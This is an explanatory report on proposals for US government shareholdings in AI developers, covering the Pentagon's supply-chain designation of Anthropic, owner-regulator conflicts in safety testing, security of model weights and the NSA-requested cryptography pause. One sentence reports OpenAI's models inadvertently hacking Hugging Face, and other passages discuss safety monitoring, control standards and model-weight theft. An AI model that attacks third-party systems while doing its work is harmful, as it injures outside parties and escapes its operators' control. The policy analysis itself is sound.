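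Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. She saw no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

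On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. That designation rests on a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly, covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that motive did not matter. Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot use an old version forever. They also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because it favoured more AI regulation.

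Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about sabotage and deception, not about a supplier that openly enforces limits in its contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

### What would shares add?

The $200 million contract gave the government little financial power over Anthropic, because the whole contract was worth about 1 per cent of the company's $16.8 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The label could cost Anthropic far more. The company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and said customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Much of the government's power as a customer therefore comes from laws that let it discourage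 other customers.

The government also has power as a regulator. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, and the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against them. The department lifted the controls around 1 July, a day before the Financial Times reported the 5 per cent proposal. No public evidence links the two events, but Washington has many ways to put pressure on a company while also discussing ownership. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

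An ordinary 5 per cent stake would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in its favour. Shareholders vote on directors and major corporate changes, not on the wording of customer contracts, and under terms like those of its Intel stake, the government would usually have had to vote with Anthropic's board. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel would have given the government a director, who would have heard the board discuss the dispute and could have pressed for a compromise. But the veto in that share, which can stop a company from closing a plant, could not have made Anthropic sign a contract. To get what Hegseth wanted, the government would have needed a right written for that purpose, such as a veto over limits on military use.

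Owning shares could even have made the government more cautious about applying the label. If the label had cut Anthropic's value by 10 per cent when the company was worth $1.75 trillion, a 5 per cent public stake would have lost $8.75 billion, more than 40 times the value of the contract. The effect would probably be weak, though, because the loss would fall on a public fund, not the Pentagon's budget. Officials might be more cautious if the Defense Department held the shares itself, as it does at MP Materials.

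A shareholding would probably help the government most by letting it apply pressure privately. The Pentagon had to issue formal findings to label Anthropic a risk, and the company could challenge them in court. Judges examined the officials' reasons and publicly disagreed about them. If a large shareholder phones the chief executive to say that a policy is unwise, there may be no decision for a court to review, and the company might give way without anyone outside knowing it had been asked.

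### The case for public ownership

Supporters mostly argue that if AI makes a few companies enormously valuable, and perhaps takes work from other people, the public should own part of the gains. Trump's talk of partnership and OpenAI's proposed fund both rest on this idea. The argument has some force, because a shareholder gains as soon as a company's value rises, whereas a corporate tax brings in nothing until the company makes a taxable profit. CSIS also notes that public stakes can make money, citing the government's rescue of the car industry in 2008.

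A government can get a share of the gains in other ways, however. CSIS describes an arrangement in which the chip designers Nvidia and AMD pay Washington part of their revenue from sales to China in return for permission to make those sales. This brings in money without making the government an owner, though it gives the government a financial interest in approving the exports. Congress could also raise taxes on very large profits, which would apply to a new competitor as soon as it became profitable, without anyone having to decide which companies count as leading.

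Another argument for a public stake is democratic control, which would require a larger one. A few executives now decide how fast to develop AI and which uses to forbid. With half the votes, elected officials could appoint directors and overrule those executives. Sanders's 50 per cent stake could give them that power if the law dealt with founders' special shares, but a donated 5 per cent stake could not.

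Which officials would vote the government's shares also matters. In the Anthropic dispute, the elected government wanted fewer limits on military use, while the company wanted to keep two. Voters who favour those limits might have been glad that the government did not control the company, while those who think elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools would conclude the opposite. Public ownership would give that decision to whoever won the last election, unless Congress put an independent body in charge of the shares.

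### Favouritism and competition

CSIS warns of cronyism, or favouring particular companies, often to benefit politicians or their friends and families. The danger would be greatest if the US government owned part of OpenAI but not of its rivals. Officials who award contracts and grant export licences would then have a financial reason to favour OpenAI. Even if they ignored that reason, a rival that lost a contract or was refused a licence could not easily tell.

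Taking 5 per cent of every leading developer would reduce this problem, because the government would gain less by favouring one over another. But it would still gain if the whole group kept its lead over newcomers. Deutscher reports that it is unclear whether Washington would also seek stakes in younger companies such as Ineffable Intelligence or AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun founded. Without those stakes, a public fund holding OpenAI and Google shares would lose money whenever a start-up took their customers. But if Washington did seek them, founders would have to expect to give up shares once their companies became successful.

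The state may also find it hard to let companies it partly owns fail. CSIS cites the example of Solyndra, a solar company that collapsed after receiving a federal loan guarantee. Republicans used the failure to attack President Obama and paid little attention to Tesla, which had benefited from the same programme and succeeded. An administration that feared similar attacks might rescue a struggling AI developer in which it held a stake. Lenders who expected a rescue would offer that company lower interest rates than a competitor with better technology but no government shareholder.

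CSIS's strongest argument for public stakes is that American companies in some industries need public capital because foreign governments cover the losses of their competitors. This fits rare-earth mining better than it fits the leading AI developers, one of which has $131 billion in the bank. A July article by Abdullahi (2026), *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, also raises the conflict between owning these companies and regulating them. That conflict would exist whether Washington bought its shares or received them as a gift.

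## Can a government enforce safety rules on an AI company it partly owns?

A government could enforce safety rules on an AI developer it partly owned if the enforcers had legal powers and did not answer to the officials responsible for the shares. The United States currently meets neither condition, because its safety testing of AI models is voluntary and the department that runs the testing also negotiates government shareholdings.

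### The checks that a stake could weaken

In pre-release testing, a government body examines an AI model before the public can use it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this in the United States. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to older arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with weakened or missing safeguards so testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for tests in classified settings.

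The developer decides what to do about a bad test result. NIST describes any product improvements as voluntary, and the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that officials are not blocking releases.

On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to design a second voluntary arrangement by 1 August. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that a developer may ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. On 9 September a coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework, which was still confidential. While it remains confidential, outsiders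 cannot check what officials look for or what they do when a model worries them.

The government has already slowed a release without owning any shares. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6, which had crossed the company's high-risk threshold for cyber capability. *The Shareholder's Brake*, published in the newsletter scenarica, recounts that OpenAI gave the model to about 20 vetted partners and waited for a government review. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, took part in early talks about a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI while also directing the work of CAISI, which tests the company's models for the government.

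The White House accord of 29 September added private checks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. On 3 December the companies and a government task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December each company must have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

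A company that misses these dates faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient if it wants to keep the client.

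In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute already tests leading developers' models, while public investors own shares in the AI company Ineffable Intelligence. The institute and the Sovereign AI Fund both started in the science ministry. So far the overlap matters little, because Ineffable had no product to test in mid-2026, and a delay that cut its value by 10 per cent would cost the British Business Bank only about $2 million. Officials might worry more about embarrassment, since the government has advertised its support for the company.

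### What a delay would cost the state

The owner-regulator conflict is much larger in the American proposal. A simple formula gives the state's loss:

state's paper loss = company's value × state's share × fall in value

At OpenAI's March valuation, a 5 per cent stake is worth $42.6 billion. If officials hold back a model and the company's value falls by 10 per cent from that level, the stake loses $4.26 billion on paper. The 50 per cent stake that Senator Sanders wants would lose $42.6 billion. scenarica uses the same example for the 5 per cent stake but puts the loss at "more than two billion dollars", which is too low.

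A delay alone probably wouldn't reduce a company's value by 10 per cent. Suppose investors discount future profits by 10 per cent a year, so they would pay about 91 cents today for a dollar they expect in a year. Delaying all of the company's future profits by six months would reduce its value by slightly less than 5 per cent, and holding back one model would delay only some of those profits. For its value to fall by 10 per cent, the company would probably have to lose customers to a competitor permanently.

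In that case the competitor gains, which offsets part of the state's loss if it owns shares in both. If rivals captured half of the $85.2 billion that OpenAI's shareholders lost, a state with 5 per cent of every developer would lose $2.13 billion instead of $4.26 billion. A rule that slowed the whole industry would produce no such offset. If OpenAI and Anthropic both lost 10 per cent of their value, using Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, a state with 5 per cent of each would lose about $13 billion. Owning part of every developer therefore reduces a government's losses from being strict with one company but increases its losses from being strict with all of them.

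Even $13 billion is only about a quarter of 1 per cent of annual federal revenue, so it would matter little to the Treasury, though it would certainly matter to the manager of a public AI fund. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, whom scenarica cites, fears that a government would become less willing to enforce safety rules that reduce the value of its own investment. Officials would feel that pressure more strongly if any of them had to answer for the fund's results.

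### Doesn't tax create the same conflict?

The government already profits from successful companies through corporate tax. The federal rate is 21 per cent, so the Treasury takes $21 of every $100 in taxable profit and leaves $79 for shareholders. A 5 per cent stake would add a claim on $3.95 of that $79.

The table applies this to OpenAI, assuming that the company's value reflects its future profits after tax and that the company will pay the full tax rate. Many companies pay less because of deductions.

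| Government's claim on OpenAI | Value | Loss if OpenAI's value falls by 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of the shares | $42.6 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Future corporate tax | About $226 billion | About $22.6 billion |
| Both together | About $269 billion | About $26.9 billion |

On these assumptions, the tax claim is more than five times as large as the proposed 5 per cent stake, so the stake would strengthen the government's existing financial motive by about a fifth. American regulators already order car recalls and take drugs off the market, even though both reduce tax revenue.

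Owning shares in an AI company can influence officials in ways that taxing it does not. Listed shares have a published daily price, and officials may have to explain why it fell, whereas nobody publishes a price for the government's future tax revenue from OpenAI. A shareholding can also give the government a reason to protect OpenAI from a competitor with safer products. Tax gives it no such reason, because the Treasury taxes whichever company wins the customers.

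According to scenarica, Anthropic has suggested a "digital dividend" funded by a tax on the AI sector. Scenarica argues that a state that taxes developers can still say no to them. This is partly right, because a sector-wide tax would remove the reason to favour one company, but if the tax paid for regular cheques to households, voters might object to any safety rule that made the cheques smaller.

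### Are banks different from AI developers?

scenarica also argues that governments could safely own banks, carmakers and oil fields because a good owner and a good regulator both want them to be healthy. An AI regulator, by contrast, sometimes has to destroy value by keeping a product off the market. Altman's model for a public AI fund was Alaska's oil fund, and Alaska never had to ask whether its oil was too dangerous to sell.

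Owners and regulators can disagree in carmaking as well as in banking. Bank shareholders often favour risks that supervisors want to limit, because shareholders keep the profit if a risky loan pays off, while depositors, insurers or taxpayers bear much of the loss if the bank fails. Carmakers and their regulators disagree because recalls cost money. General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares in the company. Federal safety officials had twice decided against a formal investigation, in 2007, when the government owned no shares, and in 2010, when it was the largest shareholder. Both decisions may have been wrong, but government ownership cannot explain the one in 2007.

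An owner of an AI developer also has some reason to want safety, because a disaster could ruin the company. But the share price reflects only the company's own losses. Suppose that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that would wipe out an $852 billion company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, and that delaying its release would remove the danger but cost the company $85 billion. The accident's expected cost to the company is only about $8.5 billion, so a fund manager who looked only at the shares would want the model released. The expected damage to everyone else is $100 billion, so a government that counted all the losses would wait.

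The numbers are invented, but the same gap between private and public losses exists in banking. A bigger difference is that AI oversight leaves more to officials' judgement. Banks must keep a minimum ratio of capital to loans, but no American federal law sets a level of hacking ability at which officials must stop a model's release. Officials who would rather not delay a partly state-owned company's model can therefore allow its release without ignoring a fixed limit.

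### Evidence from power plants and waterworks

The best evidence on whether governments enforce rules less strictly on facilities they own comes from environmental law. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities under the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. They used official records for 3,102 power plants (11 per cent publicly owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18 per cent) from 2000 to 2011, and for 4,277 water utilities (89 per cent) from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for size, state, year and the wealth of the surrounding area.

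| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of air pollution rules | 9 per cent more likely |
| High-priority air pollution violation | 20 per cent more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14 per cent more |
| Failures to test water or report results properly | 29 per cent more |
| Punishment of any kind for an air violation | 1 per cent less likely |
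| Fine for an air violation | 20 per cent less likely |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3 per cent less likely |

The 20 per cent gap in violations amounts to roughly one extra facility in every hundred, because only about 5 per cent of the power plants and hospitals had a high-priority violation in a typical year. When the researchers added every other type of facility that the Clean Air Act covers, this gap was no longer statistically significant. Of the three gaps in punishment, only the one for fines is statistically significant. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that David Konisky also warned against simple conclusions, such as that everything should be privatised.

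Konisky and Teodoro offer several explanations. Public managers often need political approval to raise money for compliance. A regulator can hardly close a city's only waterworks, and a fine falls on the taxpayers the regulator is supposed to serve. Public bodies also have better access to politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal battles over its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption through legislation.

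Most of these explanations don't fit a partly state-owned AI developer well. The facilities in the study were government property, while OpenAI would remain 95 per cent private and could pay for compliance without asking voters. The finding on fines is the hardest to apply, because if Washington fined OpenAI $1 billion, a public fund with a 5 per cent stake would bear $50 million, but the Treasury would receive the whole billion. A delay would bring the government no money to offset its loss as a shareholder, so it should find it easier to fine a developer than to hold back a model. Political access is the cause most likely to apply here, because a company whose shares pay for a popular public fund would have supporters in Congress.

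More recent research by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson, summarised in the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, gives a more favourable picture of public owners. It covered 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities that discharge wastewater. Government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, while the same actions had no significant effect on private facilities. Municipal sewage works broke discharge limits more often than private facilities did, but they were much more diligent about reporting it.

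Regulators paid less attention to other government-owned facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, than to private ones. The reason could be favouritism, or that those facilities had fewer discharge violations. Together, the two studies suggest that enforcement can work well on public property, but that regulators may be slower to use their strongest penalties there.

### How Hacking Team got its export licence back

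Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, is a closer parallel to a partly state-owned AI developer. A public body held a minority stake in the company through a venture fund, and the Italian state had to decide where the company could sell a dangerous product. The spyware secretly took over phones and computers, copied their files and switched on their cameras. Sudan's intelligence service paid €960,000 for it in 2012.

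In 2007 two venture funds invested €1.5 million in Hacking Team for a "qualified minority stake", according to PoloICT's *Innogest Capital invests in security intelligence*. One of the funds belonged indirectly to the Region of Lombardy, according to Privacy International's *Did Hacking Team receive Italian public funding?* The region owned a finance agency, which owned the firm that managed the fund. That firm's head of venture capital sat on Hacking Team's board, so the public investor could see much more of what the company was doing than the US government can at Intel, where its stake is passive.

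After researchers found signs of the spyware in countries such as Ethiopia, Egypt and Sudan, the campaign group Privacy International asked the Italian government in March 2014 to license each of the company's exports separately. That autumn the Ministry of Economic Development froze all of the company's exports under a "catch-all" clause, which lets officials restrict products that are not on any control list. The ministry cited possible uses for "internal repression and violations of human rights", according to hacked company documents examined by The Intercept (2015). It also confirmed the restriction in a meeting with campaigners (Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*).

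David Vincenzetti, the chief executive, warned a colleague that the company had about 2 million in funds, enough for four months at its spending rate of 500,000 a month. The company asked its Italian customers for help, including the military police and the prime minister's office. The emails show that it also applied pressure through its investors and funders, including the regional government. Senior military officers then intervened with the ministry.

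The ministry withdrew the freeze in November 2014. The company still needed permission for each sale outside Europe until April 2015, according to Motherboard's *Hacking Team Has Lost Its License to Export Spyware*. It then received a general licence for 46 countries, and Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked* lists Egypt, Ethiopia and Bahrain among them.

Hackers published the company's emails in July 2015, but the ministry didn't revoke the licence until the end of March 2016, almost nine months later. The ministry cited a changed political situation in one of the countries that had bought the software. Many observers assumed this was Egypt, where an Italian student, Giulio Regeni, had recently been tortured and killed. The company could still sell within the EU and apply for other licences individually. *Fear This Man* (Kushner, 2016) reports that the company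 lost about 20 per cent of its customers after the leak, and IrpiMedia reports that Memento Labs took it over in 2019.

The emails show that the company enlisted its public investor against a public regulator, but not that Lombardy's stake decided the outcome. The police and the military wanted to keep using the spyware, and their intervention may have been enough on its own. New European export rules were also due in January 2015, which gave the ministry another way to supervise the company. Lombardy's fund had invested less than €1.5 million, so it had little money to protect.

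A leading AI developer could turn to both kinds of ally for support, and each would have far more at stake. Ministries that relied on its models would want the company to keep operating, and a fund holding $42.6 billion of its shares would have much more to lose than Lombardy did.

### Could an owner be stricter?

Public ownership might also make a government more demanding. In *When the State Joins the Cap Table*, Iqbal (2026) asks whether agencies would treat OpenAI more cautiously because taxpayers owned part of it, or more aggressively because the public expected more of it. A state shareholder with a board observer could learn of a worrying test result before the developer disclosed it outside the company, whereas CAISI depends on developers to bring it their models.

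A government could also make its investment conditional on safety terms, such as 30 days of testing before every release, a report within a day of any serious accident, and a copy of all the outside auditor's findings. The contract would have to let the government pass this information to a regulator, because standard investor agreements restrict how investors can use confidential material.

No state shareholder appears to have obtained terms like these from an AI developer. The golden share in U.S. Steel shows that a government can make a company keep to a condition negotiated in advance, although that condition protected jobs rather than safety. The municipal sewage works that diligently reported their violations are weaker support because they were wholly public. Hacking Team is a discouraging precedent. A colleague of the public fund's manager sat on the company's board, yet neither The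 Intercept nor Privacy International reports any attempt by the fund to stop a sale.

Governments have the most bargaining power before they invest, when the company still wants something from them. Under Altman's proposal, the company would give its shares away and could do so without any safety conditions. A government can also set safety conditions without owning shares. Britain, for example, could require safety tests from any company that uses its public supercomputers.

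### Which safeguards would work?

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, accepts small public stakes in AI companies but wants strict limits on them. Guidelines on state-owned enterprises from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, similarly advise governments to separate owning companies from regulating them, publish their reasons for ownership and keep public purchasing open to competitors. The guidelines are not binding and mainly concern companies that a state controls, so a small passive holding can fall outside them, even one worth $42.6 billion.

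**Non-voting shares** would stop a government from using its votes to direct a company, but they wouldn't resolve the conflict over safety, because a 10 per cent fall in the shares' value costs the state $4.26 billion whether or not they carry votes. Lombardy pressured a ministry in Rome without needing a shareholder vote. Giving up votes and board rights would also remove the best argument for ownership, that an owner can see and demand more.

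**A ring-fenced fund** would keep the shares away from the ministries that test or buy AI models. This would help if the fund's managers had no part in safety decisions. Sanders's bill would put a seven-member commission in charge of the fund, and scenarica points out that the commission would have a duty to care about returns while other parts of government had a duty to prevent disasters. A rule could keep the commission out of meetings about particular models, but the president and Congress would still hear from voters who expected a dividend.

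In Italy, the region held its stake through a finance agency, a management firm and a fund, but this organisational distance did not help on its own. A fund holding donated AI shares could instead sell them over a few years and buy a broad mix of investments, so that a delay at one developer would hardly affect it. Iqbal likewise distinguishes a company's contribution to a diversified fund for citizens from direct state ownership of the company. Selling the shares would, however, mean a smaller gain for the public if AI companies grew faster than everything else.

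Published terms would let outsiders see what the state owned, what rights it had and when it could sell. Iqbal also proposes that governments record how they separate regulatory, purchasing and shareholder decisions. This record matters more than the terms, because Hacking Team's investor acted through private contacts that became public only after a crime. A useful record would list every conversation between the fund and the testers. For each model, it would also give the test dates, whether officials advised a delay and whether the developer agreed. Officials could leave out technical details that might help an attacker.

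**No preference in procurement** means a partly state-owned company must compete for government contracts like any other. Kalash wants open tenders and audit trails. These would make it harder to reward the government's own company, but an agency could still defend a supplier it already depends on, as the Italian police did. Having several suppliers would help more, because an agency that can switch models has less reason to resist a safety hold on one of them. For a time Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon allowed in classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner, but by May 2026 seven other companies had signed agreements for such work.

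**A separate regulator** is the most promising safeguard, provided it has its own powers. In October 2016 France's independent nuclear safety authority ordered the power company EDF to shut down five reactors so their steel could be inspected, although the French state owned about 85 per cent of EDF. The order cost EDF revenue, as a delay would cost an AI developer. The authority had the legal power to close a reactor without a minister's permission.

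Italy's export ministry was also separate from the regional government that had invested in Hacking Team, and it could stop exports. But as an ordinary ministry, it was exposed to pressure from the rest of the government, and it yielded to it within weeks. CAISI is in a weaker position than either because it belongs to a department that acquires shares in companies, and it cannot stop a release. Moving it to an independent agency would achieve little unless Congress also gave it the power to stop releases.

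The White House is considering whether to give the September accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, it would have to choose an enforcer. The Commerce Department would be a poor choice if it also held shares in the developers, and so would the intelligence agencies, because they use the developers' models. Yet the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, already chairs the task force that set the December deadlines.

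## Would state backing make AI developers more secure or only more secretive?

Government help could make an AI developer's models much harder to steal, but a government can give nearly all of that help without owning shares. Owning shares would not by itself make the developer much more secretive. Taking on classified projects or keeping quiet at an intelligence agency's request reduces openness more. In autumn 2026, three American developers reportedly paused research at an intelligence agency's request, although the US government has announced no stake in any of them.

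### How hard are model weights to steal?

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. A thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second from the computers that hold the weights, the same theft would take 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. It is harder to stop an employee who has a legitimate reason to handle the weights, or a foreign service that has tampered with the hardware.

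In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough budget of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state's hackers | $10 million |
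| 5 | A top-priority operation by such a state | $1 billion |

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* judged that nobody could reach security level 5 yet, and that getting there would take years of work and help from national security agencies. The need for that help is the best security argument for state backing. A rich company can hire excellent engineers, but it has no spies to find out what a foreign intelligence service is planning.

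Developers have strengthened their defences since then. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections aimed at criminal groups and most other outside attackers, roughly RAND's level 3, but did not promise to stop the most sophisticated states. No developer appears to have shown publicly that it has reached level 5, and American intelligence officials seem to doubt that any has. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these officials fear China could steal the developers' work on code-breaking, and that the companies handle their own security.

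Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but they did not explain how (Anthropic, 2026). Some vagueness is reasonable because detailed descriptions of defences help attackers, but customers and legislators then have little more than the companies' word to rely on.

### Which kinds of protection need a shareholding?

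A company does not need a government shareholder to receive warnings from an intelligence service. The service may know which engineers a foreign government is trying to recruit, or which network equipment that government has already broken into, and it can warn any company it trusts. If the warning is classified, the company needs someone with a security clearance to receive it.

A government can also vet employees more thoroughly than a private company can. A private employer can check references and criminal records, while clearance investigators also look at debts and foreign contacts and can consult intelligence files. An American company normally obtains clearances through classified contracts, so again government purchases matter more than government investment. But clearances generally go only to US citizens, and many leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. A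 developer that required clearances for everyone with access to the weights would lose some of its best people, perhaps to a competitor with weaker security.

A government can help protect an AI developer without owning a stake in it. For a fee, it can let the developer use a guarded building that blocks eavesdropping, or inspect its hardware for hidden components. It can also prosecute thieves. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure.

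A state investor could make good security a condition of funding, but a law or purchasing rule could require it of every developer. Wider coverage matters because a thief will probably target the least protected of several similar models. If Washington secured only the company it partly owned, China could steal a similar model from another company.

State involvement also brings security risks. In 2015 hackers whom American officials linked to China took the background-check records of 21.5 million people from a US government agency, so records collected for vetting became a source of intelligence. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping service. Other attackers soon used one of them in WannaCry, a worldwide attack that disrupted British hospitals. If a government received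 copies of a developer's weights, there would be another place to steal them from, and a developer with close government ties would be a more tempting target for spies.

### What outsiders learn about developers today

Leading developers publish a report with most major models, describing the model's abilities, the tests it underwent and the remaining dangers. In early September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Outsiders could not check the result, but they at least learned that OpenAI considered the model dangerous.

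Companies sometimes publish reports on their failures, too. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI admitted in a report the following month that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But private companies can also be secretive without a government shareholder. After a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023, the company told its staff but not the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later.

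California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, made some voluntary disclosures mandatory. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must explain how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights, and must publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. They must also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the summaries through California's public records law.

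The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also publish a summary of their training data. Most of the technical detail goes to officials rather than the public. The law does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

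A government could reduce each kind of disclosure in three ways.

| Disclosure | By classifying information | Through its contract as a customer | Through its interest as a shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports | Removes results of classified tests | Keeps an agency's special version out of the report | Encourages milder wording |
| Voluntary incident reports | Hides incidents on secret systems | Hides incidents at the customer's sites | Encourages delay |
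| Reports under California law | Justifies redactions | Should not override the law | Could encourage more redactions |
| Reports under EU law | Could make US results unavailable to EU officials | Should not override the law | Could encourage a narrow reading of the duty |

Classification is an especially powerful way for a state to keep information secret because it can make disclosure a crime. California lets developers redact their published reports to protect national security, although they must describe and justify what they leave out. California also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but it cannot protect someone who publishes classified test results.

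Under the executive order that governs classification, American officials can normally classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. This usually excludes a developer's own research, but it can include the results of work that an intelligence agency pays the developer to do. A 5 per cent government shareholding would probably not change this, because owning a small part of a company does not give the government control of its files. Exceptions such as secrecy orders, which stop inventors from publishing patent applications, do not depend on share ownership either.

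Like private shareholders, a state shareholder might still want fewer alarming reports, since these can lower the share price. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts hostile questions from investors if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot while Anthropic holds back for safety. But a government can also classify test results, award contracts and threaten regulation, so a developer might not treat its private request to soften a report as ordinary investor feedback.

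### The cryptography findings of autumn 2026

Developers can be quite open about their cryptographic findings when publishing them does no immediate harm. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic described two attacks its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. The first significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The second was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time, so the company could publish both without putting anyone's data at risk.

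Later discoveries were more worrying. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical flaws in some widely used internet encryption. They told the US government and discussed with it what to disclose and when. According to VandeHei, these private conversations began in the summer and involved Google to a lesser extent. The developers had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA asked them to pause the work.

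On 2 December, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices publicly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to resist quantum computers. It did not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publicly supported the faster move.

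The next day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. The companies' statement of 5 December did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

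VandeHei considers it unclear whether every developer complied with the pause, but the Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cites two anonymous people who said that all three did. One of them said that Anthropic had held back since October, and both said that Google had practically stopped in November. A partial pause might explain the difference, since a developer could stop looking for new attacks while still testing what its models could do.

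There were several reasons for the secrecy. Withholding the methods and the names of the affected systems makes it harder for attackers to repeat the discoveries before others can replace their encryption. The NSA's request to stop the research also reflected a fear of Chinese theft, since China could not steal an attack that nobody had developed. Keeping the pause itself secret is harder to justify, because a foreign service that knew the work had stopped would have learned little about the mathematics, although it might have guessed that the developers had found something important. According to VandeHei, officials and companies also worried about causing panic. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the warning.

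Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully but should not slow down the research. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, pointed out that people trust encryption because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She also doubted that a few companies or countries could keep a mathematical discovery to themselves. She has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which they would be unlikely to do if both had simply agreed to stop.

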